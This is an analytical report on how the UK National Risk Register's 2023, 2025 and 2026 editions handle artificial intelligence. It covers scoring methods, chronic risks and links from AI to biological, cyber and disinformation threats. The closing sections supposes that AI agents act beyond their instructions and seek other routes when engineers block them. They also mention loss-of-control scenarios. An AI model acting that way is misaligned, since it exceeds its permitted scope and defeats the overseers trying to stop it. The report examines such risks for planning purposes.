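# The UK National Risk Register 2025 and its treatment of artificial intelligence

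## What the National Risk Register is and how it scores risks

The National Risk Register is the UK government's public list of emergencies serious enough to need a national response, such as pandemics, floods, terrorist attacks and power cuts. The 2025 edition, published on 16 January 2025, covered 89 risks in nine themes but did not include artificial intelligence as one of the risks. The government treated AI as a chronic risk, a category outside the register's scoring, so the edition had no AI emergency with a likelihood, an impact score or a list of what responders would need. The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) replaced it in July 2026.

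The Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government, publishes the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) for people who plan for emergencies. Its intended readers are resilience practitioners, voluntary groups, businesses, operators of critical infrastructure, and academics who can challenge the assessments. It is expressly not meant for the general public, and households have a separate government website. Local planners read it alongside a community risk register, written by the local resilience partnership, that picks out the highest-priority risks in one area. England has 38 local resilience forums and Wales has four, and each brings the emergency services and other local responders together to plan.

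The register is based on a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. Each risk in it is assigned to an owner, a department or public body that must estimate how likely the risk is and how much harm it would do. The 2023 register drew on a single assessment from the year before, according to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). Owners now revise their estimates on a rolling basis as evidence and circumstances change, and the 2025 edition was the first to use this process. For example, the likelihood score for a disruption to global oil trade routes rose from 2 to 3 between the two editions.

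The Royal Academy of Engineering had proposed something similar in a review of the 2019 version of the method, which the Cabinet Office commissioned in 2021. Its *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* recommended that the timetable for reassessing a risk depend on how sensitive that risk is to technological and social change.

The public register leaves out parts of the classified assessment. A scenario for a nuclear attack on the UK is available only at a higher classification. The government removed the score for a malicious drone incident from the 2025 edition, and the register describes two of the war scenarios without scoring them. A gap in the register is therefore weak evidence about what officials have assessed in private.

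### Acute and chronic risks

The register deals with acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response, such as a major flood. A chronic risk is a continuous challenge that erodes the economy, the community, the way of life or national security, usually over a longer period. Chronic risks can affect acute ones. Climate change, for example, is a chronic risk that makes the weather that causes floods more frequent and more severe.

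Acute and chronic risks call for different responses. Emergency services and crisis teams deal with a flood, while governments deal with climate change mostly through policy and strategy. Calling a risk chronic does not mean it is mild.

Chronic risks last appeared in the register in 2020. The government has since dropped them from the classified assessment too, and it considers estimates of probability and impact less effective for systemic, enduring problems. The scoring method estimates the chance that something will happen at least once in a fixed period, which does not suit climate change because it is already happening. A separate exercise now covers chronic risks. The 2025 register listed the risks this exercise had identified. The analysis had been classified until the UK government released a public version in July 2025, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025).

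### The reasonable worst-case scenario

The owner of an acute risk must first choose which version of it to score, since a storm, for example, might bring down a few trees or cut off a region for weeks. The method uses the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk after highly unlikely variations are discarded. This scenario is a benchmark for planning, not a prediction of the most likely outcome.

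The scenario can be much worse than anything in recent experience, as it is for cyber attacks on the health service. In June 2024 attackers hit Synnovis, a laboratory company that processes blood tests for hospitals in south-east London, and the two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. In the register's scenario, ransomware (malicious software that locks data, usually to demand a payment) infects at least 90% of the computer systems in health and social care. Some data is permanently lost, and services return in phases over months to years.

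The chosen scenario can turn out to be wrong. Before 2023 the pandemic scenario assumed an illness like influenza, but the pandemic that came was Covid-19. The UK government (2026) reports that its approach now includes all five routes by which a disease can spread. It is also reviewing the whole method, partly to consider several scenarios for one risk, and plans to start applying the lessons in 2027. The Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended using a range of scenarios.

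The register generally excludes very unlikely scenarios, but it includes a civil nuclear accident that the government calls extremely unlikely, because UK law requires planning for nuclear events far beyond a reasonable worst case.

### How a risk gets its score

The register scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on both likelihood and impact. The table sets out the bands, using two of the register's example indicators for impact.

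| Score | Chance of happening at least once | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | Catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The owner first assesses likelihood. For accidents and natural hazards, the owner uses data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance that the scenario will occur within five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, the period is two years because these threats can change much more quickly (UK government, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026).

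Assessors of malicious risks consider whether anyone intends to carry out the attack, whether they have the capability, and how vulnerable the target is, because past frequency is a poor guide to an attack that has never happened. They combine these three assessments into one percentage. The entry on telecommunications shows some of this reasoning. Certain states have shown they can attack telecoms networks, but the UK has not yet seen an attack on the scale of the scenario. It is plausible that a state would show the intent under specific circumstances.

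The government uses one scale for both kinds of risk so that readers can compare them directly, but the comparison is rough because the scores cover different periods. A cyber attack with a score of 4 has a 5% to 25% chance of happening in two years, while a storm with the same score has that chance over five years. If the danger stays constant, the cyber attack's chance over five years is about 12% to 51%.

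Impact covers seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour (including public outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security, and international relations. The risk's owner scores each from 0 to 5 by the scope, scale and duration of the harm, then combines the scores into one number. The 2025 edition gives no formula for combining them, but the 2026 guide describes the result as driven by the most severe consequences across the seven dimensions. The scoring focuses on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad.

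Outside experts then challenge the draft by looking for uncertainties, questioning inconsistent scores and supplying missing information. In its July 2025 update on the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government (2025) described new expert groups on human welfare, behavioural science, security and essential services. It said economists and specialists on vulnerable people were joining for the round of updates that began that June. Each score also has a confidence rating, shown in the individual entries as lines extending from a dot on a small chart.

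### A worked example: cyber attacks on infrastructure

Risk 11 in the 2025 edition was "cyber attacks on infrastructure". It scored 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact.

A likelihood score of 4, the second highest, means a chance of between 5% and 25% over two years, but UK intelligence analysts label the same range "highly unlikely" on their standard probability scale. The register's top band starts at only 25% because all the risks in the assessment are relatively improbable.

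An impact score of 3 means "moderate". The example indicators for this score are 41 to 200 deaths, 81 to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. Each indicator measures a separate kind of harm, and an attack need not meet all of them. An attack that killed few people could still score 3 overall if it badly disrupted essential services.

Both scores are averages, because the government groups its most sensitive risks and publishes only the mean for each group. It does this to avoid revealing information that bears on national security or commercial interests. Ten entries across three of the nine themes share the score for risk 11. They cover attacks on gas, electricity, civil nuclear sites, fuel supply, government, health and social care, transport, telecoms, financial market infrastructure and a retail bank.

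These are very different events. In the nuclear entry, a cyber attack forces the controlled shutdown of one power station, which may temporarily interrupt supply. In the electricity entry, an attack brings down the entire transmission system, and everyone in Great Britain without a back-up generator loses mains power at once. Full restoration could take up to seven days, and some critical services might need months. The register lists the same national blackout separately as a systems failure (risk 26a), with an impact score of 5, catastrophic. The individual score for the cyber version is not public, but a cyber attack that caused the same blackout would presumably do at least as much harm.

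The scale makes this worse. Each step up in impact multiplies the deaths by about five and the cost by ten, so averaging the scores is not the same as averaging the harm. If one imaginary attack kills 2,000 people (a score of 5 for deaths) and another kills four (a score of 1), their average score is 3, which stands for 41 to 200 deaths. But the average number of deaths is 1,002, which would score 5.

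The likelihood score also does not give the chance that at least one attack in the group will succeed. If ten independent attacks each had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 40%. Real attacks are not independent, since the same attackers may be behind several of them, but the chance of at least one succeeding still cannot be lower than that of the most likely attack in the group. Risk 11 is useful for roughly comparing cyber attacks with other emergencies, but much less useful for judging whether the danger to the electricity grid has grown, because a change in one of the ten entries can have little effect on the average.

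### What a scored entry gives planners

The entry on public disorder, which scored 2 for impact and 3 for likelihood, is typical. The scenario is large-scale disorder with rioting, looting and arson, and the key assumption is that several flashpoints set off trouble in different urban areas, together or one after another. The entry then gives two variations, a worse one in which disorder across large parts of the UK stretches police resources, and a milder one confined to a single city or region. It also lists response capabilities, such as police support units, evidence-gathering teams, custody, mounted police and baton rounds. It ends with a short note on recovery, which identifies long-term economic damage as a risk, especially in areas already in a downturn.

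A local planner can check such a list against what is available nearby. Central government makes a similar check for the whole country. It draws up national planning assumptions from the worst-case scenarios, and in 2026 officials assessed 23 response capabilities against them.

The government plans for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, rather than trying to list every possible cause of an emergency. A plan for a national blackout, for example, should be useful whatever caused the blackout. This makes leaving a cause off the list matter less, but it still matters because some capabilities are specific to one cause. The drone entry, for instance, includes specialised police counter-drone capabilities because the government wrote a scenario about a drone at an airport.

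The 2025 edition lists chronic risks by theme in a table, with a few paragraphs of explanation, but gives no scenario, variations, scores or response capabilities for any of them. These risks can affect the scores only through their effect on acute risks. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, said that reviews of the register's entries take account of longer-term trends that could change their likelihood or impact, and that the government encourages policy makers to consider how chronic and acute risks interact. By July 2026, the guide to the new edition required risk owners to provide evidence of this interaction at every update. A chronic risk such as AI might therefore raise the score for a cyber attack, but the published score would not show how much of the rise was due to AI.

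## What the 2025 edition says about AI and what changed from 2023

The foreword and first two chapters of the 2025 edition mention AI in only two places: a two-sentence passage on page 18 and one line in a table on page 19. Both are under the heading "Chronic risks".

### The 2025 wording

The passage follows two other examples of chronic risks, climate change and antimicrobial resistance (infections evolving to survive the drugs used against them). The register explains how each of these makes an emergency worse. For instance, more people could die of secondary bacterial infections in a pandemic without effective antibiotics.

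The explanation for AI is less detailed. The UK government called AI "another risk being examined by the government" and wrote that advances in AI have implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". As examples, it said that AI could increase harmful misinformation and disinformation, and that it could reduce economic competitiveness "if handled improperly".

"Cross-cutting" is a fair description of a risk that spans the acute and chronic categories, although the passage does not use the word. But neither of the examples is an emergency in the register's sense. Disinformation is on the government's own list of chronic risks, and a country loses competitiveness over years. The government asserted a link between AI and acute risks but gave no example of one, such as a cyber attack carried out with AI. The passage also gives no timescale and does not name a responsible department.

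The table lists "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)" as one of 26 "drivers of chronic risk", which it sorts into seven themes. AI comes under technology and cybersecurity, alongside changing cyber threats, end-to-end encryption, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies. AI could plausibly affect several entries under other themes, including disinformation, terrorism, fraud and engineering biology, but the table shows no connections between entries.

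The table shows that the government counted AI as a chronic risk rather than as something in between, which the passage leaves open. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question in February 2026, Jarvis (2026) confirmed that the 2025 edition had referred to the challenges of AI "as a chronic risk".

### The 2023 and 2025 editions side by side

The two sentences on AI are identical in both editions. HM Government's *National Risk Register 2023* came out on 3 August 2023, eight months after the launch of ChatGPT, and the wording stayed in the current edition until July 2026. Most of the differences are in the surrounding material.

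| | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Foreword | one sentence naming AI | no mention of AI |
| Passage under "Chronic risks" | two sentences | the same two sentences |
| Separate panel on AI | about 200 words | none |
| Chronic risks listed | four examples, including AI | 26 entries, including AI |
| Scored AI scenario | none | none |

Oliver Dowden (2023), then deputy prime minister, wrote in the 2023 *Foreword* that technologies such as AI "are transforming our world", bringing opportunities and risks. Pat McFadden wrote the 2025 foreword for the Labour government that had taken office in July 2024. He highlighted public disorder, severe weather and the CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, and also mentioned floods in Valencia and wildfires in the United States. The 2025 foreword therefore discussed technology as an example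 of systems failing rather than as a question about AI.

The panel was the larger loss. It appeared on page 19 of the 2023 edition, and in it the UK government listed what it was doing about AI:

- The Foundation Models Taskforce, a joint effort with industry to build up British capability in large AI models, would speed up useful applications.
- The UK would host the first global summit on AI safety, where countries, companies and researchers would agree measures to evaluate and monitor the risks.
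- The National AI Strategy of 2021 set out steps towards an economy that uses AI widely.
- A white paper from 2023 had promised a central risk function, a team inside government that would identify and monitor risks from AI.

The panel contained very little about the risks themselves. It referred to "a range of potential risks" and to uncertainty about how far AI would transform society, but it did not name any harms or give any figures. The three other panels in the section were much more concrete. The organised crime panel gave the cost to the UK as at least £37 billion a year, and the antimicrobial resistance panel estimated 7,600 deaths a year in the UK and almost 1.3 million worldwide. The climate panel reported that the average UK surface temperature had risen by 1.2°C since the pre-industrial period.

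By January 2025 much of the AI panel was also out of date. The Bletchley Park summit had taken place in November 2023, and the government that made the promises had lost an election. Dropping the panel therefore removed a list of policies, some of them finished, but almost no risk assessment. The exception is the central risk function. *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*, by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks, had welcomed the emphasis on this function. The opening chapters of the 2025 edition do not mention it, so readers could no longer learn from them who in government was supposed to be watching AI.

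The 2025 edition lists 11 changes since 2023 in a table, none of which concerns AI. Two are updates to cyber attack scenarios, for health and social care and for transport, but the table gives no reasons for either. The lack of AI entries is weak evidence about AI, because the table covers only changes to the risk summaries that followed from the classified assessment, and AI had no summary to change. The table also doesn't mention the removal of the panel.

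### How chronic risks left the register

The 2020 edition, the last to treat chronic risks in full, plotted 38 categories of risk on its matrix of likelihood and impact. One was antimicrobial resistance, added that year, and three others covered serious and organised crime. Disinformation had a summary several pages long, with past examples, countermeasures and advice for the public.

The 2020 edition also included AI, but not on the matrix. Under "Long-term trends" on page 14, the UK government predicted that AI and quantum technologies would change how the economy functions and how people work, and said that much of this change might be beneficial. It discussed cyber security separately in the previous paragraph. The government said it had not assessed the likelihood or impact of any of these trends, which included climate change.

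The classified assessment that officials finished in autumn 2022 no longer included chronic risks. The *Integrated Review Refresh*, the government's March 2023 paper on foreign and security policy, called the separation of acute and chronic risks "a key methodological change" and promised a new process for chronic risks such as disinformation. Elsewhere, the paper listed AI as one of five priority technologies in which the UK wanted an advantage.

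The register followed in August 2023. Its stated reason for leaving out chronic risks was to be as usable as possible for resilience practitioners. This made the passage about AI odd, because the government's main example of what AI could do was increase disinformation, which no longer had its own summary and was no longer covered as an emergency.

Progress on the replacement was slow. *The UK Government Resilience Framework* (2023), an update from that December, reported that the government had established the new process and identified a number of key chronic risks, but elsewhere said the government was still establishing the analysis. It named AI among the longer-term challenges and, more directly than the register, as a chronic risk that can make acute ones worse. More detail was due in 2024.

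The UK government published its analysis of chronic risks on 8 July 2025, 23 months after the 2023 register announced that these risks were being removed from the register.

### What the press reported in 2023

Some coverage in August 2023 misreported AI's history in the register. *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023), published by Civil Service World, said the government had dropped AI from the register along with climate change, organised crime and antimicrobial resistance. Organised crime and antimicrobial resistance had lost their places on the matrix, but AI and climate change had never had one. The mistake is understandable, because the register itself introduced its four panels as "examples of chronic risks previously found in the NRR". For AI, that description fits only the unscored remark about the economy and work.

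Tech Monitor (2023) made the opposite error, reporting that AI appeared in the register for the first time. Hackread's *AI Flagged as “Chronic Risk” in UK Government’s Risk Register 2023 Report* made a narrower claim, that this was AI's first appearance as a strategic risk. That is easier to defend because the passage in the 2020 edition was about economic change, although "strategic risk" is not one of the register's categories.

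The American news site AlterNet went furthest, placing the rise of AI among the gravest threats in the document, together with "nuclear miscalculation", and then citing the 89 risks that had met the threshold for inclusion. The register scored a nuclear miscalculation between other countries 4 out of 5 for both likelihood and impact. It gave AI no score, so it provided no basis for ranking AI against other risks.

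Darren Jones, then an opposition Labour MP, had a better-founded complaint. Tech Monitor reported that he wrote that the register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers did not know what to do about it. He wanted the prime minister to set up a National Security Council sub-committee on AI. Labour was in power by the time of the next edition, which kept the two sentences and cut the panel.

### A downgrade or a move

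The 2025 edition removed the AI panel and the foreword's sentence on AI. It did not revise the remaining AI text, although AI systems improved quickly in the 17 months between editions. The lower word count alone does not show that the government had become less worried about AI.

However, the 2025 edition also dropped the panels on climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime, risks that nobody thinks the government had stopped taking seriously. Dowden's foreword had also named climate change, while McFadden's mentioned floods and wildfires but not climate change itself. This pattern fits a decision to remove chronic risks from the register much better than it fits a new judgement about AI. The foreword is also a poor guide to official priorities. Six months later, in his foreword to the UK government's public analysis of chronic risks, McFadden did mention AI, as an area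 where the country could build a reputation for safe and responsible use.

The evidence therefore favours the other explanation, that AI was part of a wholesale move to a separate process. In one respect, this move gave AI more prominence. In 2020 AI received half a sentence in a section on trends that the government had not assessed. By July 2025 it was one of 26 risks chosen in consultation with experts inside and outside government, and it had its own assessment of several pages.

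The move still had drawbacks for the register's users. CLTR had warned in 2023 that removing chronic risks made it important to assess them thoroughly and on time, and it wanted an analysis that included extreme risks and looked 15 to 25 years ahead. But for almost six months of 2025, local planners and businesses had a register that named AI as a chronic risk and referred to an analysis they were not allowed to read.

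The other drawback concerns the link between the two kinds of risk. The Royal Academy of Engineering, commenting on the government's response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, called the separation "an important change" but said the interaction between the two assessments "remains crucial". AI is a good test of this because the government's own wording places it in both categories.

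## How official analysis links AI to biological, cyber and disinformation threats

The government explained how AI could contribute to an emergency mainly in the Chronic Risks Analysis of 8 July 2025. The 2025 register's summaries of terrorism, cyber and state threats do not mention AI. These include the entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks and all ten cyber attack scenarios, where a link to AI would matter most. The telecoms entry comes closest, referring to attackers seeking an advantage through "advanced technological capabilities" without naming any.

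### How the analysis works

The UK government describes the Chronic Risks Analysis as its first bespoke assessment of medium- to long-term risks. The Cabinet Office produced it with the Government Office for Science. Officials first reviewed the published evidence on each risk and asked experts in government and universities to challenge it. They then considered how the risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or, where there were none, holding workshops. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other.

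The UK government published chapters on 25 of the 26 risks and was still reviewing its analysis of end-to-end encryption. Each chapter covers current evidence, examples of who or what is vulnerable, measures against the risk and possible futures, and ends with a diagram of its links to other risks. The possible futures are not predictions, and the measures may not be current policy.

No chapter gives a likelihood or impact score. An arrow in a diagram means that officials think one risk can affect another, but it does not show how often or how badly. This makes the analysis hard to use alongside the register. A planner can learn that AI might make a CBRN attack more likely, but not whether the increase would change its score in the register. Most of the register's likelihood bands cover a fivefold range, so AI could make an attack several times more likely without changing its score.

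### What the AI chapter covers

The four-page chapter on AI focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, though many of the risks also apply to other systems. It covers harms including biased decisions, breaches of privacy and copyright, fraud, child sexual abuse material, job losses, lower income tax revenue and higher energy use. The main evidence section covers misuse for cyber attacks and disinformation in one sentence. Biological weapons appear only in the diagram at the end.

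Much of the chapter's evidence was already old. Eight of its 14 references date from 2020 to 2023, and the other six are to government strategies, guidance and announcements. The headline figure, from a 2023 review, is that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, an eightfold to sixteenfold increase each year. The chapter's examples of what AI can do are generating content, passing exams and making images from text, which describe the models of 2023 better than those of mid-2025.

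The UK government lists three vulnerabilities. Biased systems could harm groups who already face discrimination, automation could replace workers in repetitive jobs, and AI could make cyber attacks easier. The measures it lists are:

- the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models
- an AI laboratory in the health service
- the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which works with universities, intelligence agencies and industry

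In the short term, the government thinks AI disinformation could increase mistrust, especially among people affected by job losses. Easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, could also help less sophisticated attackers. In the longer term, it is uncertain how many jobs AI will replace, and there could be an arms race, which would make global agreement on misuse harder to reach.

In all the security threats the chapter describes, people or states use AI to do harm. The chapter does not discuss loss of control, in which an autonomous AI system evades human oversight.

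### How AI connects to other risks

The diagram connects AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, the dominance of large technology companies and harm to vulnerable people. The other two, CBRN attacks and cyber attacks, are acute. The register's own passage on AI gives no examples of acute risks.

| Threat | Claim in the AI chapter | Acute risk it feeds | Impact score, 2025 | Likelihood score, 2025 |
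|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | frontier AI may help people design bioweapons | larger-scale CBRN attacks | 5 | 3 |
| | | medium-scale CBRN attacks | 3 | 4 |
| | | smaller-scale CBRN attacks | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber | AI could make attacks more sophisticated | cyber attacks on infrastructure | 3 | 4 |
| Disinformation | AI can create more convincing falsehoods | none directly | – | – |

The analysis closes with a section on how the risks interact, but it has no scenario in which AI worsens several threats at once. Its only remark about combining AI with another technology is positive, namely that AI and engineering biology could together help design new vaccines.

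The same section ranks risks by their number of direct connections. State threats have the most, including links to 11 acute risks, followed by terrorism, cyber security and climate change. The section does not name AI among the most connected risks. But every link counts equally, whether to a catastrophic attack or a minor one, so the ranking is weak evidence that AI matters less.

### Biological weapons

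In the AI chapter's diagram, the label on biology reads, in full, "Frontier AI may be used to design bioweapons". In the terrorism chapter, the UK government adds that terrorist groups could use AI to help design biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks and run disinformation campaigns, citing two government documents from 2023.

According to the chapter on engineering biology, which means designing and building biological parts and systems, large language models, cheaper tools and open-source resources have made the field easier to enter. Specialised scientific AI tools could also help to create new pathogens and toxins. Easier access would allow more people to attempt an attack, and better design tools would increase the harm a capable group could do. AI could also threaten farming by helping someone engineer a plant disease, although farmers can use it to spot pests.

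The analysis is inconsistent about timing. The engineering biology chapter lists weapons made with the help of AI as a short-term possibility, but the terrorism chapter puts terrorists' use of AI for more technical attacks among the longer-term uncertainties.

These claims relate to the register's CBRN risks, which include a small, targeted biological attack and a larger release in a city. The larger release could kill many people and do catastrophic long-term damage to the environment and the economy. The public CBRN scores, like those for cyber attacks, are group averages, so they include no separate likelihood for a biological attack.

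Past attacks are a poor guide to how AI could change the biological threat, because the worry is that AI would let people do things that past attackers could not. Those attacks give little reason to expect biological weapons. The UK has never had a large-scale chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The register's two smaller examples are the poisonings of Alexander Litvinenko with radioactive polonium in 2006 and of Sergei and Yulia Skripal with a chemical warfare agent in 2018. Since 2018, attackers have used blades or blunt weapons in almost 80% of terrorist attacks in the UK.

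*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot of that period could turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. The result does not rule out a small effect, and it provides little evidence about how much AI could help trained scientists.

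Models have also improved since then. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the American developer Anthropic treated that model as having reached its risk threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 it released a stronger model in two versions, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is generally available with strong biology safeguards, while biomedical and cyber security organisations must apply for Mythos. These safeguards are a precaution and do not measure how much the models would help an attacker, so they do not contradict the trial. The government's claim was weak for novices using the models available when it published the analysis, but it is harder to dismiss for the models of late 2026.

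Most of the measures in the engineering biology chapter do not depend on controlling AI, so an attacker with a design from an AI model would still have to get past them. These measures include guidance on screening orders for synthetic genetic material and a national network to detect biological threats.

### Cyber attacks

The government has better evidence for the cyber link. It expects AI to make cyber attacks more sophisticated and easier for unskilled attackers to carry out. It cites a 2024 forecast by the National Cyber Security Centre, its technical authority on cyber security, that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, though unevenly. On the probability scale used by intelligence analysts, "almost certainly" means a chance of at least 95%, which makes the forecast more definite than most other claims about AI in the analysis.

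Many UK businesses were poorly prepared for cyber attacks. In 2024, 44% of private businesses lacked basic cyber security skills, and in a 2025 government survey, 43% of businesses reported a cyber attack or breach within a year. AI could also help defenders, but the government expects some firms to adopt it more slowly and remain exposed.

The analysis includes a sample scenario based on this problem in its advice to organisations on planning for chronic risks. The advice is to pick several risks and imagine how they might combine. In the example, AI-designed ransomware makes attacks more frequent and more severe. Firms try to hire more people to defend their systems, but there are too few skilled workers, so many firms remain vulnerable. The organisation then considers how the situation might develop over up to 20 years and how it could respond.

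The damage in this scenario depends on the supply of skilled defenders as well as on AI, so training more of them would reduce the harm even if the ransomware kept improving. But the scenario is a workshop exercise and omits details a national planner would need, such as how many systems fail and for how long. The register's scenario for an attack on the health service includes those details but does not mention AI.

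By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, more than twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* by the technology site Clubic (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which would mean about 1,400 exploited vulnerabilities out of 100,000, more than double the number for 2025.

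Defenders must find a flaw before they can fix it, so finding more flaws can improve security, but fixing them takes longer than finding them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of a public list of flaws found by AI. The list had 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. This resembles the shortage of defenders in the government's scenario. The figures count software flaws, not attacks on UK infrastructure, so they do not show that an attack on the scale of the register's scenarios has become more likely.

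### Disinformation

The UK government distinguishes disinformation, which people create to deceive, from misinformation, which they spread without knowing it is false. It expects AI to make convincing falsehoods easier to produce, for example through deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), and thinks this could make them spread faster. Hostile states and terrorist groups could use such material to deepen social divisions.

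Most of the evidence in the disinformation chapter is about a problem older than generative AI. Trust in news among UK citizens fell from 51% in 2015 to 33% in 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old. The government also blames political polarisation and social media algorithms that favour popular posts over accurate ones. Foreign actors "almost certainly" tried to interfere in the 2019 general election, three years before ChatGPT was released.

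The analysis's chapter on organised crime describes a real case in which criminals used AI-generated videos of celebrities, including the financial journalist Martin Lewis, to promote scam investments.

Disinformation is a chronic risk with no score in the 2025 register, so AI could affect the scores through disinformation only if that disinformation caused or worsened an emergency. The 2026 edition added a risk of interference in democracy.

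The chapter on disinformation gives two examples of how it could worsen an emergency that has another cause. False information about an outbreak could help an animal disease to spread, and a loss of trust in the authorities could hamper the response to a flood. The register rates flooding 4 for impact and 3 for likelihood, but these scores do not show how much of the harm, if any, comes from disinformation.

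The "Attack on government" entry in the UK government's register lists election interference as a possible result of a physical or cyber attack. It does not mention disinformation, and it is unclear whether a campaign of false stories would count as an attack. The register's public disorder scenario depends on several flashpoints. A false story could plausibly create one, but the disinformation chapter's diagram has no arrow to public disorder.

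Evidence from October 2026 suggests that AI can help produce false material but does not ensure that people will pay attention to it. The Record (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that OpenAI had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention.

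Both campaigns relied on older methods to reach people, such as the front organisation and the fake journalists. This is stronger evidence for the government's claim that AI makes falsehoods easier to produce than for its claim that AI could speed up their spread. But OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detects, so the most successful ones may be missing.

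## Should AI have an emergency scenario of its own?

The government can handle AI in the register in three ways. It can leave AI out of the scored risks, as it did in 2025. It can count AI's effect on existing emergencies such as cyber attacks, as the 2026 edition does. Or it can publish a scored scenario in which AI is itself the emergency. The most likely candidate is a major incident in which AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision, act beyond their instructions.

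### The case for leaving AI out

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis did not say whether it would. He replied that the government keeps every risk under review so that the register has the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning, and that the 2025 edition already treated AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had a separate AI risk register that "covers the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK", including loss-of-control scenarios.

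The reasoning behind this position is that AI has many uses and can do harm by many routes, so a single scenario would represent it badly. AI is also a continuing pressure, like climate change, and the scoring method does not suit such pressures. When AI contributes to an emergency, people experience it as a blackout or a hospital without working computers, which responders already plan for. In another written answer in March, *National Security*, Jarvis (2026) described the aim as "flexible, generic capabilities" for the consequences that several events share. Specialists can study the more unusual dangers in a separate register.

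This division of labour works only if someone turns the specialists' work into plans. On 5 March Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the science department, answered a question about how the government coordinates preparations for loss of control over AI. He described research by the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems aligned with human goals, but did not name a coordinating body or a response plan.

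It is also unclear which department now holds the AI risk register, because responsibility for AI has moved. By October Narayan was making statements to Parliament for the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade jointly published his speech that month, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

### AI as something that worsens other emergencies

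The edition of 14 July 2026 has 95 risks, of which 87 are standalone and eight are linked scenarios. In the accompanying guide, the UK government still lists "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as a chronic risk, but says it also monitors "how current and emerging AI capabilities impact the risks" in the register. For example, it says AI "can automate the process of launching cyber-attacks", making them faster and more efficient and reducing the skill an attacker needs.

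Risk owners must now show how chronic risks "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events". Jarvis gave climate change and global supply chains as examples when he described this duty in March. The July guide added AI.

The government counted seven new risks in the edition. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) names five of them: interference in democracy, digital resilience failure, and cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The announcement said the cyber additions came "amid a rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence". Darren Jones, who had complained in 2023, while in opposition, that the register barely mentioned AI, launched the edition as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister. He said AI offered criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks.

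This approach puts AI where planners can use it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the water scenario, in which an attacker plants destructive malware in the systems that run a water company's equipment. The company can no longer monitor or control the equipment, and recovery could take several months. The company would prepare in much the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote the malware.

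Without a separate AI scenario, no one has to isolate AI's share of the danger either, which would be difficult. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, police attribute the growing cyber risk to a combination of easier access to malicious tools, AI-enhanced methods of attack and geopolitical instability.

The drawback is that readers cannot see what AI has changed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that all three new cyber attacks have a likelihood of 5% to 25% and a moderate impact. Ten cyber attacks shared those scores in 2025, so the new scores are probably group averages too, and a water company could not tell from them whether AI had made an attack on it more likely.

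The approach also works only when an AI emergency resembles one already on the list. If an AI agent causes harm that nobody intended, the event is not quite a cyber attack, because there is no attacker. It also differs from an ordinary outage because an agent, unlike a faulty software update, may look for another route when engineers block it.

### The case for a scored scenario

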